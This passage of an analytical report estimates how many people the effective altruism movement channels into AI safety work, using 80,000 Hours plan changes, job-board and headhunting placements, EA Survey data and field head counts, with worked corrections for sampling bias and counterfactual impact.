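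The CBPCs were spread across problem areas, and the quoted results do not give AI's share. In a summary of the survey by 80,000 Hours, about 59% of respondents named AI safety and policy among the most pressing problems, ahead of climate change at 49% and poverty and health at 47%. Respondents could name as many problems as they liked, so many of the 59% may have been working on something else.

According to the summary, 61% of respondents had already heard of effective altruism when they first came across 80,000 Hours. 59% said that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and the movement's online forum, had also influenced their career plans. If the same proportion held among the 266 CBPCs, about 157 of them could also appear in a similar count by the centre, in which case the two counts would contain 423 entries for 266 people.

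About 38% of respondents described their engagement with effective altruism as considerable or high, and 28% described it as mild or non-existent. Some of the CBPCs may therefore come from people whom few would call effective altruists.

All these percentages are hard to generalise because of how 80,000 Hours found its respondents. It advertised the survey three times in its newsletter, twice on its podcast, and on its website, social media and the Effective Altruism Forum. It emailed everyone it had advised and some applicants it had turned down. It also wrote to people whose plan changes it had already rated from 1 to 10, and to people it knew had found a job with its help. Team leaders sent personal messages to people their programmes had influenced.

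This is a sensible way to find as many successes as possible, but it does not produce a random sample of users. People who had just received a personal message from 80,000 Hours were likely to rate its influence highly, and 61% of respondents called it the most influential effective altruist resource for their careers, compared with 7% for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The posts on the forum and in effective altruist groups will also have increased the share of respondents who already knew about the movement. But the survey would mostly have missed people who changed careers after reading a few articles and never signed up for anything, so the true number of plan changes could be well above 266.

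### Where the series ends

80,000 Hours gave no new total of plan changes in the main text of its next review, which covers 2023 to mid-2025. Its update for late 2025 gave new estimates of job board placements instead. 80,000 Hours still cites its all-time total of over 3,000 people. That is at least 860 more than the 2,140 changes it had recorded by the end of 2018, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the definitions changed in between and the earlier figure counts some people again when their ratings went up.

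The most recent count with a date and a clear definition is from 2022, so it can't show any effect of the growth in AI vacancies on the job board in 2023 and 2024, or of the 2025 decision to concentrate on AI.

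## Placements, employer reports and headhunting

80,000 Hours also counts placements, the positions that people have taken through its services. These counts continue into 2026, so they cover years that the counts of changed plans do not. They are also stronger evidence of where people went, because a student who plans to work on AI policy may later become a management consultant instead, while an employer can confirm that someone has started at an AI policy institute.

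In one respect, a placement is weaker evidence of talent flowing to AI than a changed plan. A researcher who moves from one AI safety organisation to another after seeing an advertisement on the job board counts as a placement, although the field has not grown.

### Placements from the job board

People who find a vacancy on the board click through to the employer's website, so 80,000 Hours usually learns what happened only if someone reports it. By September 2025, it knew of 142 people who had taken up opportunities in 2024 that they found on the board, and 40 who had done so in 2025. The 2025 count was incomplete because the year was not over and reports often arrive late, so the lower number doesn't show that the board had become less useful.

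Because of these delays and gaps in reporting, 80,000 Hours expects the true number of placements to be up to three times the number it has recorded. Tripling the 2024 figure would give 426 placements, or one for every 13 vacancies. But the factor of three is a guess about the board's whole record and could be wrong for any single year.

Animal Advocacy Careers, a smaller careers group, has had the same difficulty. Its *Program 1 achievements* (2022) lists about 14,000 clicks on its job board's links between August 2021 and April 2022, and eight people who found roles through the board from 2021 to mid-2022, though the group suspected that it had missed some placements. That is one known placement for every 1,750 clicks, compared with one for every 6,800 on the 80,000 Hours board in 2024. The periods for the group's clicks and placements don't match, and users of the larger board may browse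 more, but the gap is consistent with 80,000 Hours missing a lot of placements.

The 142 can also include people who received grants. In later figures, 80,000 Hours has a category of "other placements" for fellowships, contract work, volunteer positions and scholarships. It is particularly excited about two of these, the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in US technology policy, and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. One new worker who finds MATS on the job board and later finds a research job on it could count as two placements.

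80,000 Hours has published a breakdown of its job board placements from 2018 to 2024 by organisation. The problem area is clear from the organisation's name for some placements, such as those at MATS, but not for others. For example, the breakdown includes positions now in the operations team of Effective Ventures, 80,000 Hours' former parent, where an accountant might have supported projects on several different problems.

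AI's share of the 142 placements is therefore uncertain. If placements matched the mix of listings, about 23%, or 33 people, went into AI. If they matched the interests of the board's users since the 2025 change of strategy, 88% of whom clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, the number would be 125. The actual number is probably between the two, though the 88% comes from a later period than the placements.

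### What employers reported

80,000 Hours later surveyed 91 organisations about the board. In its update for late 2025, it said the survey had revealed around 181 placements it had not known about. Some or all of these people may have started work before 2024, so the known total for 2024 and 2025, previously 182, could now be anywhere from 182 to about 363.

The number of known placements depends on how hard 80,000 Hours looks for them. It will probably learn of more in a year when it surveys employers than in a year when it doesn't, even if the same number of people find jobs.

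Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, applicants from the job board made up around 20.8% of top candidates. This suggests the board is an important source of applicants for these employers. But top candidates are not always hired, and someone who found a job on the board might also have heard about it from a friend or seen it on the employer's website.

The percentage also depends on how 80,000 Hours combined the answers. If one employer found two of its four top candidates through the board and another found five of its 100, the average of the two employers' shares would be 27.5%. But only seven of the 104 candidates, or about 7%, would have come from the board.

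80,000 Hours did not explain in the update how it chose the 91 organisations. If it mostly asked employers it works with closely, the board's share of top candidates would probably be lower at other employers. Even if all 91 worked on AI, they would amount to only 17% of the 540 organisations whose AI vacancies the board listed between March 2023 and March 2026.

The missing answers could have a large effect too. An employer that has hired several people through the board has more reason to reply than one that has hired none. If the other 46 organisations had found no top candidates there, and every organisation counted equally, the average would be

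(45 × 20.8% + 46 × 0%) / 91 ≈ 10.3%.

The bias could also go the other way, because a large company that hires many people through the board may not record where they came from. Employers that don't answer can only lower the count of placements, so 181 is probably too low even if 20.8% is too high.

Employers also told 80,000 Hours that they were getting more low-quality candidates from the job board than in 2024, though their median satisfaction with it was unchanged at eight out of ten. More applications through the board may therefore not mean that more people are getting jobs.

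### From an employer's request to a hire

Headhunting leaves a better record than the job board because 80,000 Hours knows which candidates it recommended to which employer. It ran the service from 2018 to January 2021, then paused it because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. 80,000 Hours later wrote in *Expression of interest*, an advertisement for someone to lead the service, that it had still provided shortlists for a few especially exciting roles over the previous two years.

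80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist* (2026) describes how a search works now. A headhunter talks to the hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes about the kind of person they want. The headhunter then uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write criteria for judging candidates, and the system searches the database for people who might fit. The headhunter looks through the top 100 to 300 and picks out those worth recommending. The hiring manager contacts some of these people and invites them to apply or to suggest someone else. The manager can also give feedback, which the headhunter uses to improve the results. A search typically takes the headhunter two to five hours.

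Once the employer has the list of candidates, it handles the rest of the hiring process. According to its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours does not pitch jobs to candidates or help assess them. A search can lead to the hire of someone who was never on the list, for example if a listed candidate declines but recommends a colleague who gets the job.

80,000 Hours carried out 98 searches in 2023 and 129 in 2024. It sent employers 1,416 names in the first year and 3,960 in the second, so the average list grew from 14 names to 31. By September 2025 it had carried out 491 searches since 2023, 264 of them in 2025. Much of the increase came from an automated service, launched in April 2025, which needed as little as five minutes of human work per search. By the end of the year, 80,000 Hours had shifted its focus back to searches with more human work, because it thought a few excellent searches for top organisations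 were worth more than many good ones. A rise or fall in the number of searches may therefore reflect only a change in how much work goes into each.

80,000 Hours had learned of 24 placements that its efforts had influenced, or about one for every 20 of the 491 searches. This rate may be too low, since more than half of the searches were from 2025 and many of the employers may not have finished hiring. If all 24 placements came from the 227 searches of 2023 and 2024, the rate would be about one in nine.

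The service was much larger by August 2026. De Santis (2026) reported 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter, and more than 40 people placed since 2025. Both this placement total and the earlier 24 can include placements from 2025, so adding them would count some people twice. Forty placements over about 20 months is about two a month.

Hiring managers contacted recommended candidates more than 2,000 times in that quarter, 2.7 times as often as in the quarter before, according to 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead* (2026). These contacts don't represent 2,000 different people, since an engineer who hears from five employers counts five times. At the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours had published a narrower figure of 647 "strong new leads", people whom a hiring manager contacted and hadn't known of before. Comparing the 647 with the 2,000 would exaggerate the growth if some of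 the later contacts were with people the managers already knew of.

Almost all headhunting placements are in AI because the service works for employers in AI safety and governance, including related organisations in biosecurity and field-building. The number of placements can therefore show how many people 80,000 Hours helps into such jobs, but not how many would have preferred to work on something else.

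It is also getting harder to assume that the people placed are effective altruists. The service originally used the advisors' own network to recommend "talented and altruistic candidates". The database lead might now look for candidates through partnerships with fellowships and training programmes. In its strategy, 80,000 Hours says it decides whom to help by how much impact the help would have, and leaves open that these people could include some with less altruistic motives. Effective altruists may therefore have made up a larger share of placements in 2019 than in 2026, but 80,000 Hours has not published the figures needed to check this.

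### How much of the hiring the database covers

The database contains more than 16,000 people, well above the 2020 estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists. Even so, 80,000 Hours says that roughly half of the people who got the jobs it sought candidates for had never been in the database. For its highest-priority searches, the share was closer to two-thirds.

80,000 Hours also estimates a one in six chance that the person an employer hires was on the list it sent. If both estimates apply to the same searches, a typical group of 12 hires would look like this:

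| Where the person was | Hires |
|---|---|
| Not in the database | 6 |
| In the database but not on the list | 4 |
| On the list | 2 |

So even when the right person was in the database, the search found them only about a third of the time. 80,000 Hours says it can miss people because it doesn't know enough about their experience, strengths or interests. It thinks the service is limited most by the quality of this information and the number of people in the database.

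The half of hires missing from the database matters more to anyone using its records to measure movement into AI. These employers asked 80,000 Hours for help, so they probably have closer ties to it than most. If half of their hires were not in the database, the proportion is likely to be higher among employers that never asked. Some of the missing people may be committed effective altruists who found work through friends, and others may be experienced specialists with no connection to the movement. Neither group is in the database, so its records can't be used to tell them apart.

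A hired person's presence on the list is also weak evidence that the search mattered. If each of the 187 searches in the 2026 quarter led to one hire, the one in six figure would mean that about 31 of the people hired were on the lists. 80,000 Hours knew of only about 40 placements for the whole period since the start of 2025. Late reports and unfilled jobs probably explain part of the difference. But managers may also have already known some of the people on the lists, who might then have got the jobs anyway.

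### Would someone else have taken the job?

80,000 Hours has a stricter category for hires that a search made possible, and in its review it reported 15 of these in 2025, for roles that "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled". In each case, the employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering and who had not applied by another route. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is hard to know what would have happened without a search.

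The two conditions are good evidence that this person would not otherwise have got the job, but much weaker evidence that the job would have stayed empty, because the employer might have had a good second choice. To find out, 80,000 Hours would have to ask each hiring manager whom they would have hired instead, and whether they would have kept looking.

One placement can add much less than one worker to AI safety, on average. If a job would otherwise have stayed empty with probability p, hiring someone from outside the field adds an average of p workers, assuming that anyone else hired would also have been a newcomer.

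If she already works in AI safety, her old job matters too. Let q be the probability that her old employer replaces her with a newcomer. With the move, the two jobs employ an average of 1 + q people. Without it, she stays in her old job and a newcomer takes the other one with probability 1 − p, so the average is 2 − p. The move therefore adds

(1 + q) − (2 − p) = p + q − 1

workers, which can be negative.

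To take invented numbers, let p be 40% and q 80%. If 60 of 100 placements are newcomers and 40 are people already in the field, the field gains

60 × 0.4 + 40 × (0.4 + 0.8 − 1) = 24 + 8 = 32

workers. All 100 placements would be genuine, but fewer than a third would translate into extra workers.

Nobody has published an estimate of p for these jobs, and there are arguments for both high and low values. The forum post *80,000 Hours says we need more people* argues that jobs on the board seem to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials, so the people the field needs are probably already applying. If so, p is low. It could be low even if good applicants were scarce, because an organisation short of managers may hire the same number of people regardless of how many good applicants it has.

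On the other hand, Barnes has pointed out that many applicants with impressive credentials lack the background knowledge that AI safety jobs require. An employer that asks for a headhunter's help may also be struggling to find anyone suitable, which would make p higher for headhunting than for the job board. But it might only want more candidates to choose from. In 2025, 80,000 Hours wrote that the number of impactful roles was the main limit on its automated searches, which is weak evidence that p was low.

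A hire can be valuable even when p is zero and the number of workers stays the same. If the second choice would have done half as much useful work as the person hired, the hire adds half of that person's output. If the second choice would have done 90% as much, the hire adds only a tenth.

People who come from other fields also leave work behind. If an engineer's new job in AI safety does ten times as much good as her old one, and nobody replaces her, the loss cancels a tenth of the new job's value. If the new job does only twice as much good, the loss cancels half. 80,000 Hours thinks that jobs differ enormously in how much good they do, so it would expect the loss to be small in most cases. The loss could be large for someone who leaves an important job in pandemic prevention, another problem that 80,000 Hours ranks near the top.

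The runner-up may still work in AI safety. If she takes a job that another organisation had been unable to fill, the field still gains a worker, but at a different employer from the one that reported the placement.

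## Surveys that ask effective altruists what they work on

80,000 Hours' counts of changed plans and placements cover people it has helped. Researchers can also survey effective altruists about what they work on, whether or not 80,000 Hours helped them. The main survey of this kind is the EA Survey, though its newest published figures on the problems people work on are from 2019.

### How the survey finds and sorts people

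In 2018 and 2019 the survey was a project of Rethink Charity, and Rethink Priorities analysed the results. Rethink Priorities now runs the survey. The movement has no membership list to sample from, so the organisers advertise the survey, and anyone who feels at all connected to the movement can answer. In 2024, 29.4% of respondents came through a direct email, 18.5% through 80,000 Hours and 14.6% through the blog Astral Codex Ten.

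The survey is therefore not fully independent of 80,000 Hours. If the organisation's audience has become more interested in AI since 2025, the people it sends to the next survey will probably be more interested too. AI could then look more popular even if nobody else in the movement had changed their mind.

Since 2019, respondents have rated their own engagement with effective altruism from 1 to 5, with examples to guide them.

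| Level | Engagement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Has heard of effective altruism |
| 2 | Mild | Has spent about five hours on the 80,000 Hours website |
| 3 | Moderate | Subscribes to the 80,000 Hours podcast, or regularly goes to a local group |
| 4 | Considerable | Has been to a major conference, applied for career coaching or organised a meetup |
| 5 | High | Helps lead a group, or works at an organisation aligned with effective altruism |

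Rethink Priorities usually treats levels 4 and 5 as highly engaged and the rest as less engaged.

The examples given for each level affect who chooses it. Applying for a call with 80,000 Hours is enough to fit level 4. Level 5 is partly defined by where people work, and 202 of the 456 people who chose it in 2019 worked at organisations aligned with the movement. An AI safety researcher at a large technology company might be just as committed and still choose level 3 or 4. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* acknowledges that the scale may not capture dedication, and that people near London or San Francisco can reach the higher levels more easily because more conferences take place there.

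### From fields of employment to problems

Whetstone's *EA Survey 2018 Series* covers 2,607 people who considered themselves effective altruists. Of these, 43% worked full time, 27% were full-time students, and 5% were unemployed and looking for work. The most common fields of employment were technology, education and nonprofits, but more people chose "Other" (14%) than any of them. These categories don't show who works on AI safety, because someone who tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and someone who builds shopping websites could both have chosen technology.

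The organisers also asked people that year how highly they prioritised different causes. Global poverty was the most popular, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, but the more involved groups gave it a lower priority and AI a higher one.

In 2019 the survey included a question on which causes people were researching, studying or working on. Rethink Charity gave two different accounts of the answers in the same post. The post's summary lists AI risk and "meta" work, such as building the movement, as the most common. In the main text, improving rationality, decision-making and science came first, followed by AI risk, mental health and global poverty. Meta work and AI risk led only among people who had worked at effective altruist organisations, so the summary probably describes that group.

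Few of the people who worked on AI can have been doing technical research for long. Of the 1,206 respondents who listed areas in which they had at least three years of work or graduate study, 103 listed machine learning and only 13 listed technical AI safety. The rest of those working on AI had presumably started recently, were still students, or did something else, such as policy.

### The estimate of 430 people in AI

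In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*, Benjamin Todd used the 2019 survey answers to estimate how much of the movement's labour went to each problem. He looked at people who had chosen level 5 and, because they could name several problems, scaled their answers to add up to 100%. He also estimated how the movement's funding was divided in 2019.

| Problem | Share of current work, level 5 | Share of funding |
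|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 10% |
| Movement building, rationality and cause prioritisation | 37% | 6% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 13% |
| Global poverty and health | 6% | 44% |
| Biosecurity | 4% | 10% |

Todd then converted the shares into people. The total in his table is 2,357, so AI's share is

0.18 × 2,357 ≈ 424.

He gives 430, presumably because he worked with unrounded shares.

The head count came from another part of Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 40% of highly engaged effective altruists had taken the survey. There were 926 respondents at levels 4 and 5, which implied a total of

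926 / 0.4 = 2,315.

Todd mistook this for the number at level 5 alone. The estimate for level 5 was 456 / 0.4 = 1,140, and 18% of that is about 205 people, less than half his figure.

In October 2021 Todd added a note that the head count covered both levels 4 and 5, but he left the text and table unchanged, so the 430 still appears under a heading about people at level 5. It is a reasonable estimate for the two levels together, because Todd found that the answers from level 4 were very similar, with slightly less work on problems that affect the long-run future.

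Scaling the answers makes it harder to tell how many people worked on AI. If respondents named an average of m problems each, the share who named AI was 18% × m. If they each named one, 18% worked only on AI. If they averaged two, 36% worked on AI, or about 850 of Todd's 2,357, but many of them would have given it only part of their time. The figure of 430 is closer to an amount of labour than to a number of people, and it is a generous estimate because the question also covered studying.

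Some other categories probably include work that has little to do with the movement. An effective altruist with an ordinary job as a clinical psychologist, for example, might name mental health. The AI risk category is less likely to include such jobs, since few people outside the movement and the AI safety field would describe their work that way. Removing these jobs would raise AI's share a little.

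Todd also combined labour with money by guessing that a year of work was worth $100,000, which put AI at 13% of the movement's total resources. He warned that the guess could be wrong by a factor of ten. Such an error would change AI's share little, because AI had 10% of the money and 18% of the labour, and its combined share must lie between the two.

Todd concluded from the funding that it was unfair to describe effective altruism as dominated by AI. Attendees at a 2020 meeting for leaders of the movement thought AI should get 28% of the movement's resources, about twice the share Todd estimated AI had. He noted that many attendees worked for organisations focused on the long-run future, which may have influenced the result.

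### What later surveys have measured

Todd wrote that the 2020 survey did not include the question about current work, and the published results for 2022 and 2024 don't break down respondents' work by problem. The planned posts for Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024* cover demographics, how people get involved, which causes they prioritise, community information and geography. The 18% from 2019 is therefore still the newest published figure for AI's share of the work effective altruists do.

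Respondents in 2022 and 2024 described their main career strategy. In 2024, 18.5% chose research, 15% chose earning to give, and 14% were still deciding. The share earning to give was up from 10.2% in 2022, so at least one group that mostly doesn't work directly on AI had grown. But a researcher could be studying AI, malaria or chicken welfare, so these answers can't be used to work out how many respondents work on each problem.

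The 2024 survey also added a question about people's main approach to doing good. Overall, 28.7% worked full time on a cause they considered impactful, 26.5% focused on giving money, and 26% were building skills for later. Among highly engaged respondents, 42.4% worked full time on such a cause, compared with 11.7% of the less engaged.

This sets a rough upper limit on AI. If 42.4% of highly engaged people work full time on all impactful causes combined, the share who work full time on AI can't be higher. The actual share is 42.4% multiplied by AI's part of that work. If AI's part is still 18%, it is

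0.424 × 0.18 ≈ 8%,

and if AI's part has risen to half, it is 21%. With the 2019 head count of 2,315 highly engaged people, these shares would mean about 180 or 490 people. The movement may be a different size now, but even with a fixed size the possible answers differ by a factor of almost three.

The same calculation suggests that fewer than half of Todd's 430 worked on AI full time. If 42.4% of highly engaged people also worked full time on impactful causes in 2019, that was about 980 people, and 18% of 980 is about 180. The other 250 or so would be students and people who worked on AI part time.

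### Why a high rating is not a job

The 2024 survey has much more data on opinions. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that about 70% of respondents rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about the same proportion gave global health and poverty that rating. AI's average rating has risen steadily since the organisers first included it, and by 2024 it was level with global health at the top.

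People rated each cause separately and could give several of them the highest rating, so the 70% is not a share of workers. AI was a top priority for 35% of respondents, global health for 30%, animal welfare for 21%, biosecurity for 15% and mental health for 5%. These five figures alone add up to 106%, which would be impossible if they counted full-time jobs, since a person can have only one.

Putting the two questions together gives a minimum for the gap between opinions and jobs. Only 28.7% of respondents had full-time work on any impactful cause as their main approach. Even if every one of them rated AI highly and worked on it, at least

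70% − 28.7% ≈ 41%

of respondents rated AI highly but had some other main approach to doing good. That is 59% of everyone who rated it highly. The true figure must be well above this, because some of the people with full-time jobs work on animal welfare or global health. (The two questions had slightly different numbers of respondents, which makes the calculation approximate.)

The gap makes sense because the rating question was about how the movement should use all its resources, including money as well as labour. Someone who thinks global health is the top priority may sensibly keep a job in finance and donate to malaria charities, and someone who thinks the same of AI may fund researchers. By Todd's figures for 2019, global health had 44% of the funding but only 6% of the work of the most engaged people.

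Other people want to change jobs but haven't managed to. In the 2019 survey, 58% of those who answered a question about getting more involved wanted a career in one of the movement's cause areas. 607 people had never worked at an effective altruist organisation but had applied to one or planned to work at one, while 207 currently worked at one. Of those asked what stopped them from becoming more involved, 29% said there were too few suitable jobs and 23% said it was too hard to get one.

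Ratings also depend on the wording of the question. In the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which reports a separate survey of effective altruists, one participant noted that people may call a young field more "promising" than a mature one even if they think the mature one should have higher priority. A rise in the number of people who call AI promising could therefore mean something different from a rise in its priority rating, and neither would measure how many people had taken a job in AI.

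The ratings are still weak evidence that people are moving toward AI work. Highly engaged respondents rate AI higher than others do, and they are also much more likely to work full time on a cause they consider impactful. If people tend to choose work they consider important, AI's share of the work has probably risen since 2019, though the ratings can't show by how much.

### Who answers and who doesn't

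The EA Survey's results depend heavily on who volunteers. Rethink Priorities estimated that 40% of highly engaged people had taken it, based on several comparisons. A poll in a chat group shared by 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre, found that 11 of 28 people had taken the survey. Comparing the number of forum members in the survey with the number of active forum accounts gave 40%, and comparing the number of local group members in the survey with organisers' estimates of regular attendance gave 43%.

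The agreement is reassuring, but all three comparisons involve people close to the movement's institutions. The poll is also small. Its result, 11 out of 28, is consistent with a true rate from 24% to 58%, although the other comparisons make the extremes less likely.

What matters most for AI's share is whether people who work on AI answer at the same rate as everyone else. Suppose AI accounts for 18% of the work in the survey, 40% of the people who work on AI take part, and only 20% of the others do. AI's true share is then

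(18 / 0.4) / (18 / 0.4 + 82 / 0.2) = 45 / 455 ≈ 10%.

If the two rates are the other way round, it is

(18 / 0.2) / (18 / 0.2 + 82 / 0.4) = 90 / 295 ≈ 31%.

So the same survey result could correspond to a tenth of the movement or nearly a third.

Response rates may be low in other causes. A forum user who had worked with large animal welfare organisations guessed that fewer than 10% of their staff read anything about effective altruism beyond animals, and that far fewer took the survey. Their absence makes AI's share look too high if they were drawn to their jobs by the movement's arguments but don't read its forum. Staff who have never thought of themselves as effective altruists are correctly left out.

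The surveys can also miss people who work on AI. In the 2019 analysis, Rethink Priorities excluded anyone who said they could not be described, even loosely, as an effective altruist, or who did not broadly subscribe to the movement's ideas. This excluded about 360 people, though around half of them did not finish the survey. Someone who joined an AI safety team because of effective altruism and later stopped identifying with it would have been excluded if she took the survey. She probably would not have taken it, because she would no longer read the forum or newsletter where she might have seen it.

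A survey of effective altruists leaves out people who went into AI because of the movement but no longer consider themselves part of it. That is fine for counting the effective altruists who now work in AI, but it undercounts the talent the movement has sent there. The number of people left out could be large, because a career can last decades longer than someone's interest in a movement.

Some senior people may also choose not to respond. Rethink Priorities says it has heard that some leading figures in the movement worry about being identified from their answers. It considers this worry unfounded and suggests that they skip questions about their employer and city. Those who did so would still count as respondents, but analysts would know less about where the most senior people work.

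Comparisons over time are harder because the number of respondents fell 42%, from 3,567 in 2022 to 2,078 in 2024. The number has always varied a lot, so this drop is not good evidence that the movement shrank by that much. 1,621 people answered the question about gender in 2020, compared with 3,245 in 2022 and 1,916 in 2024, so 2022 may have been the unusual year.

The fall doesn't seem to have changed the balance between highly engaged and less engaged people. If h is the share of respondents in 2024 who were highly engaged, the figures for full-time work imply that

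42.4h + 11.7(1 − h) = 28.7, so h ≈ 55%.

Applying the same method to the career strategies in the 2022 survey also gives about 55%. A change in engagement is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in AI's rating between the two years. But people who work on AI could have become more or less likely to answer the survey than equally engaged people in other fields.

The two surveys also reached mostly different people. Rethink Priorities can match respondents who log in or give the same email address. Of roughly 3,200 people it could track from 2022, only about 730 appeared in the 2024 data. The others may have left the movement, skipped the survey or used a different address. Comparing the two years therefore mixes changes in people's careers with changes in who answered. The 730 would be a much better group for studying movement between problems. If Rethink Priorities had asked them in both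 years what they worked on, it could have counted how many moved into and out of AI.

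## Head counts of the AI safety field

The EA Survey records where effective altruists work. A head count of the AI safety field is based on jobs instead, so it includes people who have never heard of effective altruism and people who have left the movement. It can show how fast the field is growing, but finding out who is joining requires other evidence.

### Counting organisation by organisation

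The fullest independent count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). McAleese listed organisations that do AI safety work and guessed how many full-time equivalents each had (two half-time people make one) from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The total in September 2025 was about 1,100 full-time equivalents. Of these, 604 were in technical research at almost 70 organisations, and about 500 were in policy, governance, advocacy or other non-technical work at 49.

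The largest technical entries were the UK AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40, the evaluator METR with 31 and Google DeepMind with 30. These figures are rough. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another pointed out that the research group Apart was listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It is now listed once, with 30. McAleese acknowledged that the method leaves out people at large companies who work on safety only some of the time.

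The 80,000 Hours job board suggests that head counts depend heavily on how the field is defined. It listed about 1,260 AI roles in 2024, more than the number of people McAleese found in the whole field a year later. Anthropic alone posted 253 of the board's AI roles over three years, several times the 40 safety researchers McAleese counted there. Some of those postings were repeats or were to replace people who had left. But many must have been for work that McAleese would not include, such as information security.

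McAleese estimated that the technical workforce was growing by 21% a year and the non-technical one by about 30%. The 30% rate is hard to interpret because it comes from fitting a straight line to the data. Under a straight-line fit, the workforce grows by the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls as the total rises.

Both rates also depend on the assumption that each organisation has had its current number of staff since the year it was founded, because McAleese had no earlier staff numbers. The model therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. It includes growth from new organisations but not from hiring at existing ones. One reader recalled at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015. The model had about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high. If the early figures are too high, growth since then has been faster than in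 the model.

McAleese had made a similar estimate in 2022, of about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years would mean growth of 40% a year, but the two counts cover different lists. Adding up only those organisations in the 2025 tables that already existed in 2022 gives about 680 people, so the increase splits into

680 − 400 = 280 from revising the 2022 figure, and

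1,093 − 680 = 413 from growth since then.

(The tables add up to 1,093, slightly less than the rounded total.) About 40% of the apparent growth therefore comes from changes in the count. Some of the 280 were already working at organisations that McAleese missed in 2022. Those organisations hired the others later, so they do represent growth, but the new model counts them as being there from the start.

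One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep going up, and suggested that the true current figure might likewise be 50–100% higher than the estimate. McAleese replied that the change of model explained part of the increase. If the reader is right, there were about 900 to 1,200 technical workers in 2025.

### Why 80,000 Hours' figures differ

80,000 Hours has published several estimates of its own.

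| Year | People counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Working to reduce existential risk from AI | About 300 (90% range: 100 to 1,500) |
| 2026 | Working on AI alignment and control | About 1,000 |
| 2026 | Focused on the most important challenges from AI | A few thousand |

The last figure comes from Qureshi (2026), *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for the 80,000 Hours website. The figure of 1,000 comes from the same organisation and year, so the gap between the two must be almost entirely due to different definitions. Qureshi's "challenges" include loss of control to AI systems as well as a small group using AI to seize power.

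It is not obvious where the extra people work, because 80,000 Hours puts the number working on many other AI risks in the tens. Even ten such risks with 50 people each would add only 500. Policy and governance probably supply many of the rest. If McAleese's 500 non-technical workers grew by 30%, there would be 650 of them by September 2026, and

1,000 + 500 + 650 = 2,150,

which is about the lowest number anyone would call "a few thousand".

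Growth explains only part of the difference between 2022 and 2026. At 21% a year, 300 people would become

300 × 1.21⁴ ≈ 640

after four years, well short of 1,000. The 2022 definition was also broader than alignment and control, so the fairer comparison is with the few thousand. Getting from 300 to 3,000 in four years would take growth of 78% a year, far more than McAleese found on any reading of the data. The 300 was therefore probably too low. The range around it was wide enough to allow for this, since it went up to 1,500.

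The AI safety field may be growing more slowly than the AI industry. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 human researchers work on frontier AI, or up to ten for every person working on alignment and control. A reader of McAleese's analysis thought the number of researchers improving AI's capabilities was growing by 30–40% a year. If that number grows by 35% a year while the technical safety field grows by 21%, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers falls by about 10% a year. This could happen even with a steady flow of effective altruists into AI safety.

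### How many are effective altruists?

A team page shows people's names and job titles but not whether they consider themselves effective altruists. The best available check is to compare the head count with the EA Survey, which shows that they measure slightly different things. The organisations in McAleese's tables that existed by 2019 had 346 people between them, even with the model's generous assumption about past staff, while Todd estimated that 430 highly engaged effective altruists worked on AI that year.

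The count of 430 effective altruists exceeds the head count for the whole field, probably because only about 180 of them worked on AI full time. If all 180 were at the organisations McAleese lists, they made up about half of the field in 2019.

The answer is less certain for recent years. The 2024 survey is compatible with about 180 to 490 highly engaged effective altruists working on AI full time, or 16% to 45% of McAleese's 1,100. This range assumes the movement is still the size it was in 2019, and it leaves out less engaged effective altruists and people who no longer identify with the movement.

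The mix of employers suggests that the share has fallen. Of the non-technical workers in McAleese's tables, 50 are at the European AI Office, which the European Union set up in 2024, and 25 are at the UK AI Security Institute. Neither body existed in 2019. Governments mostly recruit from the civil service, law and industry, so many of these people probably have no connection to effective altruism.

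Koehler's *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* includes anonymous comments from people close to the effective altruism movement who had read a draft. One wrote that people no longer need effective altruism to persuade them to work on AI safety. Another thought that many of the most promising people in the field had come through the movement, and that this had long been true.

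In a reply to the published piece, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, said that when they started there in 2020, effective altruism had seemed necessary just to get people thinking about catastrophic risks from AI. The field had since grown much larger, but the grantmaker thought effective altruists in it were still outperforming others "person-for-person", for instance in founding new research agendas.

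These opinions come from people who fund or promote effective altruism and who may be most impressed by people who think as they do. The opinions also concern the most promising workers, who could nearly all be effective altruists even if most workers were not.

### Did career advice bring them in?

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a survey in which Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, questioned several hundred people in the field. More than 60% said a particular fieldbuilding project was a main influence on their choice of career. Fieldbuilding means bringing people into a field and training them, and career advice is only one part of it. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a member of Coefficient Giving's staff lists 80,000 Hours alongside the course provider BlueDot Impact, the Centre for Effective Altruism, university groups and many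 other projects.

The 60% is therefore the combined share for all these projects, and 80,000 Hours' own share must be smaller. A funder is also likely to know the people its grants have helped better than those who entered the field on their own, and the 60% would be too high if the sample had the same bias. It could also be too low, because people may forget an article they read years ago that first interested them in AI.

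Several projects often influence the same person's career. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 64% of respondents said the Effective Altruism Forum had influenced their career plans, and 44% said the same of the main effective altruism conferences. Those respondents worked on many problems, but there is no reason to think that people in AI safety had fewer influences.

### What training programmes show

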